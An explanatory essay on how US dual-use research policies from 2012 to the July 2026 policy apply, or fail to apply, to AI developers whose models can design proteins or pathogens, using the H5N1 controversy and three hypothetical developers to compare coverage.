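# Does dual-use research policy cover AI developers whose models could make scientific breakthroughs?

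## What dual-use research review is and why AI development raises a question for it

Dual-use research policies put extra review on legitimate life-science research whose results someone could misuse to cause great harm. A study of how a virus spreads, for example, helps vaccine designers but could also help someone make the virus spread further. Specialists call the most worrying work dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies open to seriously harmful misuse. Ideally, a funder or research institution reviews such a project before it starts, weighs the danger against the benefit, and asks for changes or turns the project down.

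Officials wrote dual-use research policies with people who handle microbes in mind. AI developers can now build models that predict the shapes of proteins, propose new ones, and answer biologists' questions about experiments, and they can do so without entering a laboratory. Whether dual-use review covers these developers depends on the wording of each policy, who funds the work, and what happens to the model afterwards. In the United States, it mostly does not cover them at present. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Whether review should cover these developers depends partly on what it was originally meant to catch.

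### From the Fink report to the H5N1 papers

American dual-use policy grew out of *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 National Academies report known as the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who led the committee that wrote it. The report described a "dual use dilemma" in which the same techniques serve medicine and bioterrorism. The anthrax letters that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001 had made this concern urgent. Existing rules protected laboratory workers and their surroundings from exposure to dangerous organisms, but nobody had the authority to assess whether a proposed project's potential for misuse outweighed its benefits.

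The committee wanted prior review for seven kinds of experiment: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make a pathogen more virulent or a harmless microbe dangerous, help a pathogen spread, change which hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or help turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. The committee limited the list to experiments on microbes and their products because it judged self-replicating agents and their products to be the most imminent biological threat. It expected the list to grow.

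Under the National Academies committee's proposal, local biosafety committees would do the first review, and an expanded committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) would take the harder cases. The review would apply whoever funded the work, including businesses. The committee preferred to rely heavily on scientists governing themselves, because each judgment depended on expert knowledge and the details of the case. It noted in passing that expertise in one field may not be enough to judge results in another.

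The government set up something narrower. In March 2004 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2004) announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), with up to 25 voting members, to advise federal agencies on dual-use research that those agencies conducted or supported. Its remit did not cover privately funded research. The fields from which HHS meant to draw members ranged from molecular biology to food production and scientific publishing, but did not include computer science. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces US policy from the Fink report through NSABB to the later policies and finds that, up to and including the 2024 policy, they still applied only to federally funded research.

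The board's hardest case came in the autumn of 2011 and involved two NIH-funded studies of H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both reported forms of the virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. Before these studies, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, so the finding mattered to anyone preparing for a pandemic.

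The board feared that someone with bad intent could use the details to repeat the work, and it advised the journals to publish the conclusions without them. HHS passed this advice on as a non-binding recommendation. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members called their advice "unprecedented" for the life sciences. In January 2012 the authors and other H5N1 researchers voluntarily suspended the most contentious experiments for 60 days.

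In March 2012 the board largely reversed itself after reading revised manuscripts, questioning the authors and hearing a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote for publishing Fouchier's after further revision. The majority thought the data would not enable misuse in the near term and might improve flu surveillance. The minority thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that the surveillance benefits would come soon. On April 20, as The Scientist reported, the NIH director and the HHS secretary agreed that the journals should publish both papers in full.

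Eighteen experts read the same manuscripts, and a third of them disagreed with the rest about how directly someone could misuse one of the papers. Their review also came very late, after the viruses had been made. NSABB members agreed that scientists and funders should catch dual-use problems early in the research, well before a manuscript exists. The first government-wide DURC policy came out the same week. Caution had a downside too. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University argued that scientists know less than they should about the H5N1 now circulating in birds and cows because research on it has been so hard to do.

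### Five questions about a project

The wording of US policies has changed several times, but reviewers must still answer roughly the same five questions about each project.

1. **Is it life-science research?** The U.S. Government now counts bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data, so a project can qualify without a laboratory. Training a model on protein sequences looks like a fairly clear case. Training one on a large part of the internet, with biology papers somewhere in the pile, does not.
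2. **Does it involve a covered agent?** Earlier policies relied on lists of named pathogens and toxins, and the 2026 policy has a broad definition of a harmful biological agent. Either way the definition describes physical things. A genetic sequence in a file is not obviously one of them, and the numerical weights of a trained model are further off still.
3. **Can one reasonably expect a listed outcome?** The lists of outcomes closely resemble the Fink committee's seven. A virologist's protocol names an organism and a planned change to it, so an expert can estimate what will come of it. A model has no such protocol, and what comes of it depends on what its users later ask for.
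4. **How directly could someone misuse the result?** The H5N1 board divided on this point. With a model, much skilled work may lie between an output and any harm. The size of that gap depends partly on uplift, the increase in what a person can accomplish with the model's help compared with the same person without it.
5. **Does the funder or institution fall under the policy?** In the United States this has meant federal money for the life sciences.

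A "no" to any of the five questions generally takes a project out of mandatory review. For the H5N1 studies, a reviewer could easily answer yes to four of them, and the argument was all about the fifth, directness. A model developer's work can fall outside mandatory review much earlier, on the questions about the agent, the outcome or the funding.

Dual-use review is difficult even for ordinary laboratory work. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers for two days to work through the policy issued that year. Participants complained that key terms lacked clear definitions and that two institutions could read the same rules differently. One said that the people responsible for applying the policy "literally don't know how to apply this." That policy was mostly about pathogens. Asking the same offices to judge a neural network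 would add a subject that many of their staff have had no reason to learn.

### Three senses of being a dual-use researcher

Calling an AI developer a "dual-use life-science researcher" can mean that the developer is legally covered, that an institution reviews its work, or that it has the moral duties of such a researcher. People who argue about the label often switch between these meanings, but in practice one can apply to a developer without the others.

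In the United States, dual-use research policy applies mostly through conditions on federal funding. A recipient who breaks them can lose current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. These penalties have little effect on a company that takes no federal money, and the U.S. Government concedes that stopping the most dangerous experiments at every American organisation would require further legislation.

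Institutional review reaches somewhat further. A university that receives federal life-science funds has to check all of its life-science research against the policy's definitions, including projects paid for by a foundation or a company. A firm with no federal funds can also voluntarily set up a committee to review its developers' work, and the government strongly encourages firms doing research of the relevant kinds to adopt equivalent oversight.

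The moral duties do not depend on funding. The National Academies' Fink committee held that biological scientists have an "affirmative moral duty" to avoid contributing to biological warfare or terrorism. Because nobody can guarantee that knowledge will never help an attacker, the committee held that scientists owe only reasonable steps, which the research community should work out. It presented this as one application of scientists' general duty to use their knowledge and skill for human welfare. If the duty comes from that general one, it is hard to see why it would apply only to biologists. A developer who can foresee that a model will help someone make a pathogen more dangerous seems to owe reasonable steps as well. This does not settle whether a government should enforce the duty through dual-use review or in some other way.

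### What developers build, and what happens next

In silico research is done entirely by computer, without handling organisms or chemicals. It is older and broader than AI, and includes simulations such as Los Alamos National Laboratory's EpiCast, which models how a respiratory disease spreads through a population.

A biological design model is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological structures. AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold, both released in 2021, predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Later tools help design proteins. RFdiffusion generates new protein structures, and ProteinMPNN finds amino acids to fit a structure that the user wants.

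General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on broad data for many tasks. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) excluded such models but covered language models that developers had trained or fine-tuned on biological data. The separation is not strict, though, because the report also considered general-purpose models as assistants that operate specialised biological tools, which gives users the benefit of both.

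Work with any of these models involves three separate activities. Building a model means choosing data and training on it, which produces a file. Directing it means giving it a particular goal, such as designing a protein that binds a chosen target. Making or publishing the result comes last, when a laboratory produces the molecule or someone posts the design. Fouchier's group planned its experiment, carried it out and wrote it up, so a single review could in principle have followed the whole project. A model's builder, however, may never meet the person who directs it, and a third party in another country may do the laboratory work.

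Releasing the model is a further act. At the opening of the National Academies workshop, the philosopher Alex John London distinguished conducting computational research from disseminating its products, which include models, software, datasets and sequences. A developer who posts a model for download gives others a means of reaching many findings that nobody has yet seen, whereas a journal that printed an H5N1 paper released one finding, and a board could at least read the paper and debate its risks. Journals normally expect authors to share data and code, and they handle biosecurity exceptions case by case. Valda Vinson of *Science* told the workshop that journals "don't really have a good general solution."

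Specialists disagree about which activity deserves scrutiny. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired the 2025 National Academies study, told the same workshop that AI designs are hypotheses on a computer and become a concern as biological agents only when someone makes them physically. On that view, review can wait until the laboratory stage. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos warned that dangerous designs may come from code instead of nature, and wanted safeguards in place beforehand. The disagreement is largely about how much laboratory work separates a design from a working organism. While that work is long and uncertain, review at the laboratory stage catches most of the important risks. As the work shrinks, the case for earlier review gets stronger, and it is much the same case the H5N1 board made in 2012. The government's 2024 policy, since replaced, assigned the board to propose ways to identify and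 reduce the risks of in silico research, computational models and datasets, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*.

### Three hypothetical developers

Three invented cases make it easier to see what each policy does.

**Developer A** is a university group that uses a federal life-science grant to train a model on viral proteins. Because this is federally funded biology, the open questions are whether training a model on data from viruses involves an agent, and whether anyone can expect a listed outcome from the training itself.

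**Developer B** is a company that trains a general-purpose model and receives no federal life-science funds. It may have far more computing power and users than Developer A, and some of those users will ask about viruses. It also has the weakest connection to dual-use policy, because it doesn't meet the funding condition, regardless of what biology its work involves.

**Developer C** is the same company once it pays a laboratory to test the model's designs. The laboratory handles biological material, and if it receives federal life-science funds, it has to check the work against the policy even though the developer does not. Developers B and C can have identical models.

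## The United States policies of 2012 and 2024

American dual-use policy has counted computational biology as a life science since 2012 but has not required review of it. This is because the 2012 and 2024 policies each start with a broad definition but require review of only a small part of what it covers.

### A broad definition and a short list

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research*, issued on March 29, 2012, defines DURC as research that reviewers can reasonably expect to produce information, technologies or products that someone could misapply "directly". The misuse must pose "a significant threat with broad potential consequences" to public health, crops, animals, the environment, materiel or national security. The definition does not require the research to involve a microbe. A trained model is a technology, so if someone could use it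 directly to cause harm on that scale, the research that produced it would seem to qualify.

The definition of life sciences is also broad enough to cover AI work in biology. It includes "all disciplines and methodologies of biology", and its examples include bioinformatics and modeling. A group that trains a model on virus genomes fits this definition about as well as a group that grows the virus.

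But federal agencies had to review only some of the research that fitted the definitions. They had to look for projects that involved at least one of 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium, highly pathogenic bird flu and the smallpox viruses. The project also had to produce, aim to produce or be reasonably likely to produce at least one of seven effects. Five largely repeat the Fink committee's list, such as disrupting immunity and changing which hosts an agent infects. The other two are making a population more susceptible to an agent and re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent from the list of 15.

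An agency asked whether a project met the definition of DURC only after the project had passed both tests. The broad definition could therefore exclude projects from review but not add any.

The word "involves" in the 2012 policy left some doubt about whether it covered work done only on computers. Under that text, a project could involve Ebola virus because the laboratory stores the virus or because a student has downloaded its genome.

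### The government considers computer experiments and leaves them out

In February 2013 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) proposed a companion policy that would make universities and other research institutions responsible for finding DURC themselves. OSTP asked the public whether the policy should also cover in silico experiments on the biology of the 15 agents.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) records only 38 responses. They came from universities, hospitals, a public health laboratory, professional associations, a citizens' group and private individuals, and none came from a company. Thirteen comments addressed possible additions to the policy's scope. Two favoured adding in silico experiments, and two more asked for guidance on how to review such studies if the office added them.

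In 2014, OSTP left out computational work to limit institutions' workload, not because it had found such work harmless. It reasoned that many institutions had never overseen DURC before and should start with a small, well-defined set of projects, and it promised to reconsider the scope once they had some experience. At the time, OSTP had little reason to think hard about models that could design proteins.

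One commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research that could produce one of the seven effects. Reviewers could then have considered whether a computational project might produce one of them. The final policy excluded computational projects before reviewers reached that question, because it covered only research that "directly involves" the listed agents in forms that scientists have not weakened.

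NIH's *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014), the official guide for institutions, describes a six-step review. In the first step, the institutional review entity, the committee that assesses possible dual-use projects, checked whether the research directly involved a listed agent. If it did not, the review ended. NIH did not count in silico experiments, or work that used only genes from the agents, as directly involving an agent. It gave the same answer for the 2012 policy, and this removed most of the doubt about what "involves" meant.

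NIH repeated in the same passage that the life sciences include bioinformatics and modeling. The combination is consistent but odd, because a committee could agree that a project was life-science research, suspect that someone could misuse its results, and still have no duty to examine it. NIH told institutions that they could choose to review more than the policy required.

The 2014 policy extended to some privately funded research. According to NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight* (2014), an institution that received any federal life-science funding and worked with any of the 15 listed agents had to review all its research with those agents, including projects that a company or foundation paid for. Institutions included corporations, so a company that met both conditions could fall under the policy.

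### Two categories of research

On May 6, 2024, OSTP issued a single policy to replace both earlier ones and gave institutions a year to prepare. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) also incorporated a 2017 framework for research on potential pandemic pathogens and divided covered research into two categories.

**Category 1** is roughly the old DURC category with a longer list of agents and toxins. The list includes every agent on the federal select agent lists, all pathogens in the highest of the four NIH risk groups and most in the second highest. A project must involve a listed agent or toxin and be reasonably likely to have one of nine outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or a new toxin. The institution or the funding agency must also judge that the project is DURC, so a project with a listed agent and a listed outcome doesn't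 automatically qualify.

**Category 2** covers a smaller and more dangerous group of experiments, which must meet three criteria. First, the project must involve, or be reasonably likely to result in, a pathogen that could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause at least moderate disease. Second, it must be expected to make such a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity in humans, or to create, use or transfer an extinct pandemic pathogen or a known pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP). Third, it must be judged that the work may produce, use or transfer a PEPP or an extinct pathogen that could seriously threaten public health, health systems or national security.

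The funding agency decides on Category 1 projects. Category 2 projects also go to a department-level panel. In both categories, the experiments cannot begin until the agency approves a plan to reduce the risks.

Both categories depend on what reviewers can "reasonably" anticipate. Under the 2024 policy's definition, an outcome qualifies if people with relevant expertise "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". They don't have to be confident that it will occur, but an outcome that is technically possible yet highly unlikely does not count.

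This test is usable for an experiment on a virus, which other virologists can judge from the plan. With a model, it is unclear whose expertise is relevant and what they should estimate. A machine-learning researcher and a virologist may each understand half of the question. Training a model does not itself make anything more transmissible, but the model may help someone do so later. If the model has millions of users, that outcome could be fairly likely overall even if almost none of them would attempt it. The definition refers to "experiments", one at a time, and gives no way to add up risk across users.

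### From "directly misapplied" to "only minor" modification

The 2024 policy also rewrote the definition of DURC. It replaced the 2012 requirement that someone could "directly" misapply the results with a requirement that someone could misapply them to do harm "with no, or only minor, modification". It dropped the word "broad" before "potential consequences", so research that risks serious but contained harm could more easily qualify.

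The H5N1 board split over how directly the research could be misused. The new wording is more concrete because reviewers can ask how much someone would have to change a virus, a protocol or a dataset before it became dangerous.

The phrase can be applied to AI in two ways, with opposite results. A user can ask a model for a dangerous design without modifying the model, so a capable enough model easily meets the test. But the design can't harm anyone until a laboratory makes it, which may take a great deal of skilled work. The policy does not define "modification", so it is unclear whether that work counts. A literal reading favours counting the model, because modification means changing a product, not making a physical copy of a design. A reader who thinks the phrase replaced "directly" without changing its purpose would count the laboratory work and reach the opposite result.

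Nobody had to resolve this, because Category 1 still required a listed agent. The policy defines a biological agent as a microorganism, infectious material, or a natural, engineered or synthesized component of a microorganism that can cause disease, damage or environmental harm. A synthesized gene might qualify, but a sequence file or a set of model weights does not easily fit this definition.

The definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) is broader than the scope of review. The 2024 policy acknowledges that some research outside the listed agents and outcomes may pose the same risks, and encourages researchers to "remain vigilant" for it. An AI developer could therefore do research that meets the policy's definition of DURC but falls outside its scope of review.

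In October 2024, other officials published *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) in the Federal Register. It referred to the policy's definition of dual-use research while discussing protein design tools, viral vector design tools and foundation models trained on biological data, but it did not extend the policy's requirements to any of them.

### Section 6.2.2 and the models it describes

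The 2024 policy explicitly addresses AI in section 6.2.2, "Research Outside of Policy Scope". The government encourages institutions to oversee in silico research that could lead to models "directly enabling the design" of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) or of a "novel biological agent or toxin". An institution that follows this advice weighs the benefits against the risks, decides whether the research should go ahead, and where appropriate plans how to share the results and data responsibly.

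The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) states, "The scope of the Policy does not cover in silico research." Researchers may assess such work "on a voluntary basis".

Within those limits, the section is fairly broad. It applies regardless of who funds the research, and it covers projects that "could result in" a model of the relevant kind, which is an easier test to meet than "reasonably anticipated". The term "novel biological agent" is also very broad, because the policy defines biological agents to include microorganisms that cause death or disease in any living organism, and bacteria are living organisms. Under a literal reading, a model that designs new viruses to kill bacteria, perhaps to treat infections, enables the design of a novel biological agent.

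The phrase "directly enabling" is therefore the main limit on scope. The government gives one kind of example, a tool designed to predict genetic or protein changes that would make a pandemic pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or better at evading immunity. Such a tool gives its user something close to a specification. The guidance extends the same advice to other tools with comparable risks.

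Some tools are fairly clearly not covered. Los Alamos's epidemic simulator EpiCast does not design a pathogen, though it might help people plan either a response or an attack. A program that searches the scientific literature can help a designer without directly enabling the design. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold is harder to place. It helps at one stage of a design, but the user has to propose the protein and know what it should do. The best reading is probably that a structure predictor contributes to design, while a tool that proposes harmful changes directly enables it. A developer who combined the two into one automated system would have a weaker argument that the system is not covered.

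Section 6.2.2 can be read in two ways when applied to general-purpose models. The official example is a tool "designed to" predict dangerous changes, which suggests that the developer's purpose matters. Nearly every general-purpose model would then fall outside the section. The policy's text, however, refers to what a model could enable, which suggests that only its abilities matter. In that case, a company could train a covered model without intending to, and might find out only by testing the finished model. The second reading better fits the reason for dual-use review, which concerns legitimate work with unintended uses. But section 6.2.2 describes in silico *research* in biology, and training on a large part of the internet does not easily fit that description.

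Many of the tools that clearly qualify are useful to vaccine designers. A model that predicts which changes will let a virus escape antibodies could help a company choose its next vaccine, but it is also close to the government's own example of a risky tool. Elsewhere, the guidance recommends computation as a safer option. It gives the example of a hypothetical study of what makes a dangerous coronavirus transmissible, where the researcher could reduce the risk by studying mutations in silico instead. This is sensible advice for preventing laboratory accidents, but it does less to prevent misuse, because the simulation may become the sort of tool that section 6.2.2 warns about.

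A university that followed the government's suggestion might also have lacked suitable reviewers. The 2024 policy requires a review entity to have at least five members and expertise in biosafety and biocontainment, but it does not require anyone who understands machine learning. The guidance gives the options of publishing results in full, in part or not at all. It also states that best practices for in silico work "remain under development".

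### Research without federal money

Section 5.4 of the 2024 policy covers institutions that receive federal money and also do privately funded research. Federal agencies that have the authority should require such American institutions to attest that they review their privately funded Category 1 and Category 2 work in the same way as their federally funded work, and to report each year how many studies they oversaw. The policy created no new legal authority over private research, so it depended on whatever power each agency already had.

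Section 6.3 covers institutions with no federal life-science funding. If they do life-science research with identifiable safety or security risks, the government "strongly" encourages them to adopt similar oversight. It also said it would consider other ways to promote such oversight outside the policy. OSTP gave almost the same encouragement in 2014, when it confirmed that institutions without federal life-science funding did not have to comply.

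Section 6.2.2 thus applies to a private AI company's computational research, and section 6.3 applies to the company as an institution. Both sections are voluntary advice, which the company can disregard without penalty because it has no federal funding to lose.

### The in silico working group

The government did intend more work on models. On November 21, 2024, NSABB received a new charge concerning AI in the life sciences. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Department of Health and Human Services Names Rachel Levinson as Chair* (2025) announced on January 7, 2025, that Levinson, of Arizona State University, had been appointed to chair the board. She described the board's AI task as developing a "roadmap" for AI's rapid advance and its uses in biology.

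By that month the board had a 12-person working group, which Levinson and the policy consultant Sarah Carter co-chaired. NIH's *Working Group on in silico Research and Computational Models Roster* includes Su-In Lee and T. M. Murali, both from university computer science departments, and the philosopher Alex John London. Newton Wahome, who led AI work at a vaccine-funding organisation, was also a member. This was a change for a board whose founding announcement in 2004 had not mentioned computer science. Nobody in the group came from a company that builds general-purpose models, so it was better equipped to judge a university's protein design tool than a chatbot.

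It is unclear whether the group completed its roadmap. The White House set aside the policy behind the group's work less than six months after the board received its charge. London co-chaired the National Academies workshop in April 2025, and the National Academies (2025) cited section 6.2.2 as a reason for holding it.

### A policy that stopped on the eve of its start date

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. NIH (2025) had issued instructions for its grant recipients on January 10. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

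Institutions then had to work out which rules applied. On May 6 NIH announced that the order "supersedes" the 2024 policy's implementation at NIH. The next day it withdrew the January instructions and published a new notice, *Implementation Update* (2025), which called the 2024 document "the proposed DURC/PEPP Policy", although the policy was already final. The National Academies described the order as having rescinded the policy itself on May 5. Later the University of Maine warned its researchers that NIH had rescinded the May notice too.

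NIH's account and the National Academies' account have different implications for the older rules. The Congressional Research Service had explained in *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* that the 2024 policy would supersede the 2012 and 2014 policies "once in effect". If it never took effect, there is a good argument that the older policies remained in force. But the 2024 document states without qualification that it "supersedes" them, and a compliance officer could reasonably have concluded that they no longer applied. The safest description is that the 2024 policy never began to operate at NIH as planned and had no settled successor for more than a year. The 120 days ran out in early September 2025, and the replacement arrived in July 2026.

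The confusion mattered less for AI developers than for virologists. Neither the old policies nor the 2024 one required review of purely computational work, so AI models would not have faced mandatory review however the legal question was resolved. But developers did lose a current federal policy that encouraged them to seek review voluntarily.

### Developers A, B and C under the three policies

The table gives the result for each of the three hypothetical developers, treating the 2024 policy as if it had taken effect on schedule.

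| Developer | 2012 policy | 2014 policy | 2024 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**, a university group with a federal grant, training a model on viral proteins | Arguable from the word "involves", until NIH excluded in silico work in 2014 | Not covered, because the work does not "directly" involve an agent | Not covered, but the government "encourages institutional oversight" if the model could directly enable a dangerous design |
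| **B**, a company training a general-purpose model without federal life-science funds | Not covered, because review applies to research that is "Government funded or conducted" | Not covered, because institutions that "receive no USG funds" for life sciences are exempt | Not covered, and at most "strongly encouraged" to adopt oversight |
| **C**, the same company paying a laboratory to test designs | Not covered, because the money is private | The developer is not covered. A federally funded laboratory is, if it uses one of the 15 agents, "regardless of the source of funding" | The developer is not covered. A federally funded laboratory may have to review "non-federally funded" Category 1 and Category 2 work |

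Developer A's model comes closest to being covered. The developer has the federal grant and does life-science research under any interpretation, so the project lacks only a physical agent. If Developer A grew a listed virus to collect its training data and expected one of the listed outcomes, the virus work would need review, but the training still would not. A worried colleague could at least have cited the 2024 policy when asking the review committee to look at the model.

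Even the voluntary advice may not apply to Developer B. The 2024 policy defines a research institution as a legal entity that "conducts life sciences research", and the company could argue that it builds software and leaves biology to its customers. That argument is weaker if the company hires biologists to improve the model's answers about viruses.

The longer list of agents in 2024 matters for Developer C. Suppose its model designs a pathogen unlike any that exists, and a federally funded laboratory wants to build it. The pathogen would probably fall outside the 2014 list, which names 15 agents. Under the 2024 policy, the institution must assess a new agent that has no risk group, and the agent counts for Category 1 if it needs one of the two highest levels of laboratory containment. Category 2 has no list of agents and covers any work that is reasonably likely to result in a pandemic pathogen.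 Either category can bring the laboratory's experiment under review before anyone makes the organism, but neither stops the company from continuing to train the model that designed it.

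## The United States policy of July 2026

Under the 2012 and 2024 policies, computational work wasn't subject to mandatory review, largely because it didn't involve a listed pathogen or toxin. The July 2026 policy has no list, so it could have covered much more AI work, but one sentence about in silico research keeps most of that work outside its prohibitions.

### An order about laboratories

President Trump's Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), was about laboratory work on pathogens. It halted the 2024 policy a day before that policy was due to start. In the opening section, Trump warned that dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research could cause "widespread mortality" and accused the Biden administration of overseeing it too weakly.

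The order ended federal funding for such research in countries like China and Iran, and in countries whose oversight the government considers inadequate, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It also suspended federally funded DGOF research until a new policy was ready. In addition, it called for a strategy to "govern, limit and track" certain research done without federal money, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*. If any part of the order ever applies to private AI companies, it will probably be that strategy.

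The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) approved the resulting policy on July 20, 2026, and the government released it on July 28.

### What the policy bans and what it reviews

DGOF research is research with a biological agent that meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful
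2. weakening a helpful immune response or a vaccine
3. making the agent resist useful treatments or escape detection
4. making it more stable or better at spreading
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or large trade losses in agriculture. The first outcome explicitly includes creating mirror organisms, which are life forms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Nobody has made one, so the policy clearly covers an agent that could not have been on a list of known pathogens.

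The policy sorts research into four categories. Only two of them require a biological agent, which matters a great deal for computational work.

| Category | Must it involve a biological agent? | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| DGOF research | Yes | Banned |
| Potential DGOF research, which "could potentially" have a listed outcome | Yes | Possible after independent review to ensure that the work is not DGOF |
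| Life-science research abroad involving an entity of concern | No | Banned |
| Other life-science research that could pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | No | Possible after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's oversight |

A scientist who wants federal money must first decide whether a project is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attest to that in writing. If it might be potential DGOF research, the scientist and the institutional review entity prepare an analysis of risks and benefits. Before an agency can fund the project, they must also write a plan that changes the experiments to make sure no DGOF research happens. A single independent, government-wide review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides.

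This review has a narrower purpose than the one the Fink committee proposed. Reviewers mainly have to establish that a project falls outside the banned category, and they cannot approve DGOF research on the grounds that its risks seem manageable. Benefits still count to some extent because, according to a footnote, applying the definition includes weighing possible vaccines and treatments against the potential harm.

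Besides losing grants and being banned from new ones for five years, violators could be sued under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Recipients must confirm that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which makes such cases easier to bring. An agency may also treat one researcher's violation as the institution's. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists declared that their work was neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research. A funded scientist whose work may have become DGOF research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

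### Two sentences on computational research

The policy covers proposals to "create or modify" an agent that came out of in silico (computational) research, if doing so would count as DGOF or potential DGOF research. "Purely computational" work is "not prohibited", even if it designs new kinds of agent, as long as it involves no entity of concern.

The two sentences are consistent only if "create" means physically making something. If designing a virus on a computer counted as creating it, the first sentence would cover much of the work that the second protects. The policy therefore distinguishes designing an agent from making one. Lynda Stuart defended nearly the same distinction at the National Academies workshop.

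The new policy covers more laboratory work than the policies of 2012 and 2014. It can apply to a proposal to build a designed virus even if the virus resembles nothing on any list, and the duty to assess the virus begins when someone plans to build it. But a scientist still has to predict how an organism that has never existed will behave. The main evidence may come from the model that designed the virus, and the scientist may not know how far to trust that model.

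The word "purely" makes the policy's scope unclear for some projects. If a model proposes proteins, a laboratory tests them, and the developers retrain the model on the results, the project as a whole is plainly not purely computational. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes autonomous laboratories that run experiments with little or no human participation, so few people might be needed to run such a project. But the policy's first sentence refers to a "proposal". If a university applies for one grant to train the model and another to test its designs, the training looks purely computational, and the policy does not specify whether reviewers should consider the two applications together.

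The policy gives no reason for treating computation differently. The difference was not an oversight, since the administration's AI Action Plan had warned in July 2025 that AI could open new ways for attackers to make pathogens, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. The administration was also promoting AI in biotechnology through its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and may not have wanted to slow that work. There is also a scientific argument for waiting. The Congressional Research Service points out that an AI-generated design may not work, and that someone has to synthesize and test it to find out.

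### Whether "not prohibited" means "not reviewed"

The 2024 guidance stated that the policy's scope "does not cover in silico research". The 2026 wording states only that such research is not prohibited. It could still require review, because two of the policy's four categories are for research that is allowed after some kind of review.

Every institution with federal life-science funding must first check all its life-science research against the four categories. This includes computational biology, because the policy's definition of life sciences still covers bioinformatics. A group training a model on protein sequences must therefore assess whether the project falls into any of the categories, and its leader must attest to the answer when applying for federal money. Under the 2024 guidance, assessing such a project was voluntary. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk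 Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes enhanced review and reporting requirements for "all life sciences research".

Independent review, however, covers potential DGOF research, which must be research "with a biological agent". The definition of an agent is close to the 2024 one and includes biologically derived toxins. A sequence file or a set of model weights still does not easily fit it. On this reading, the evaluation ends once the group establishes that nobody will handle an agent.

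The better reading is that federally funded institutions must evaluate purely computational work in the United States but don't have to send it to the independent review body. There is a reasonable argument against this reading. If a digital design could never count as a biological agent, the drafters did not need to say that designing one is allowed, so perhaps they thought some computational work would otherwise meet the DGOF definition. In that case, the second sentence lifts the ban but leaves independent review in place for work that might be potential DGOF research. This argument is weak, though, because the sentence also clearly serves to reassure readers and remind them of the restriction on foreign partners. Brief agency guidance could settle the question.

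The "significant negative societal consequences" covered by the policy can also include an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from spreading true information. AI models could plausibly cause this kind of harm. Scientists identifying DGOF research must consider "technological, informational, epistemic" risks as well as biological ones. For a virologist, this could mean thinking about what a published dataset would allow someone else to do. That question would be at least as relevant to a developer about to post a model's weights online, but under the policy it arises only when a biological agent is involved.

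Developers also lost some guidance, because the 2026 policy has no equivalent of section 6.2.2 of the 2024 policy, which gave voluntary advice on overseeing models that could enable dangerous designs. Universities must now check more computational projects against definitions that almost none of the projects will meet, and they have less federal advice on the rare project that worries them.

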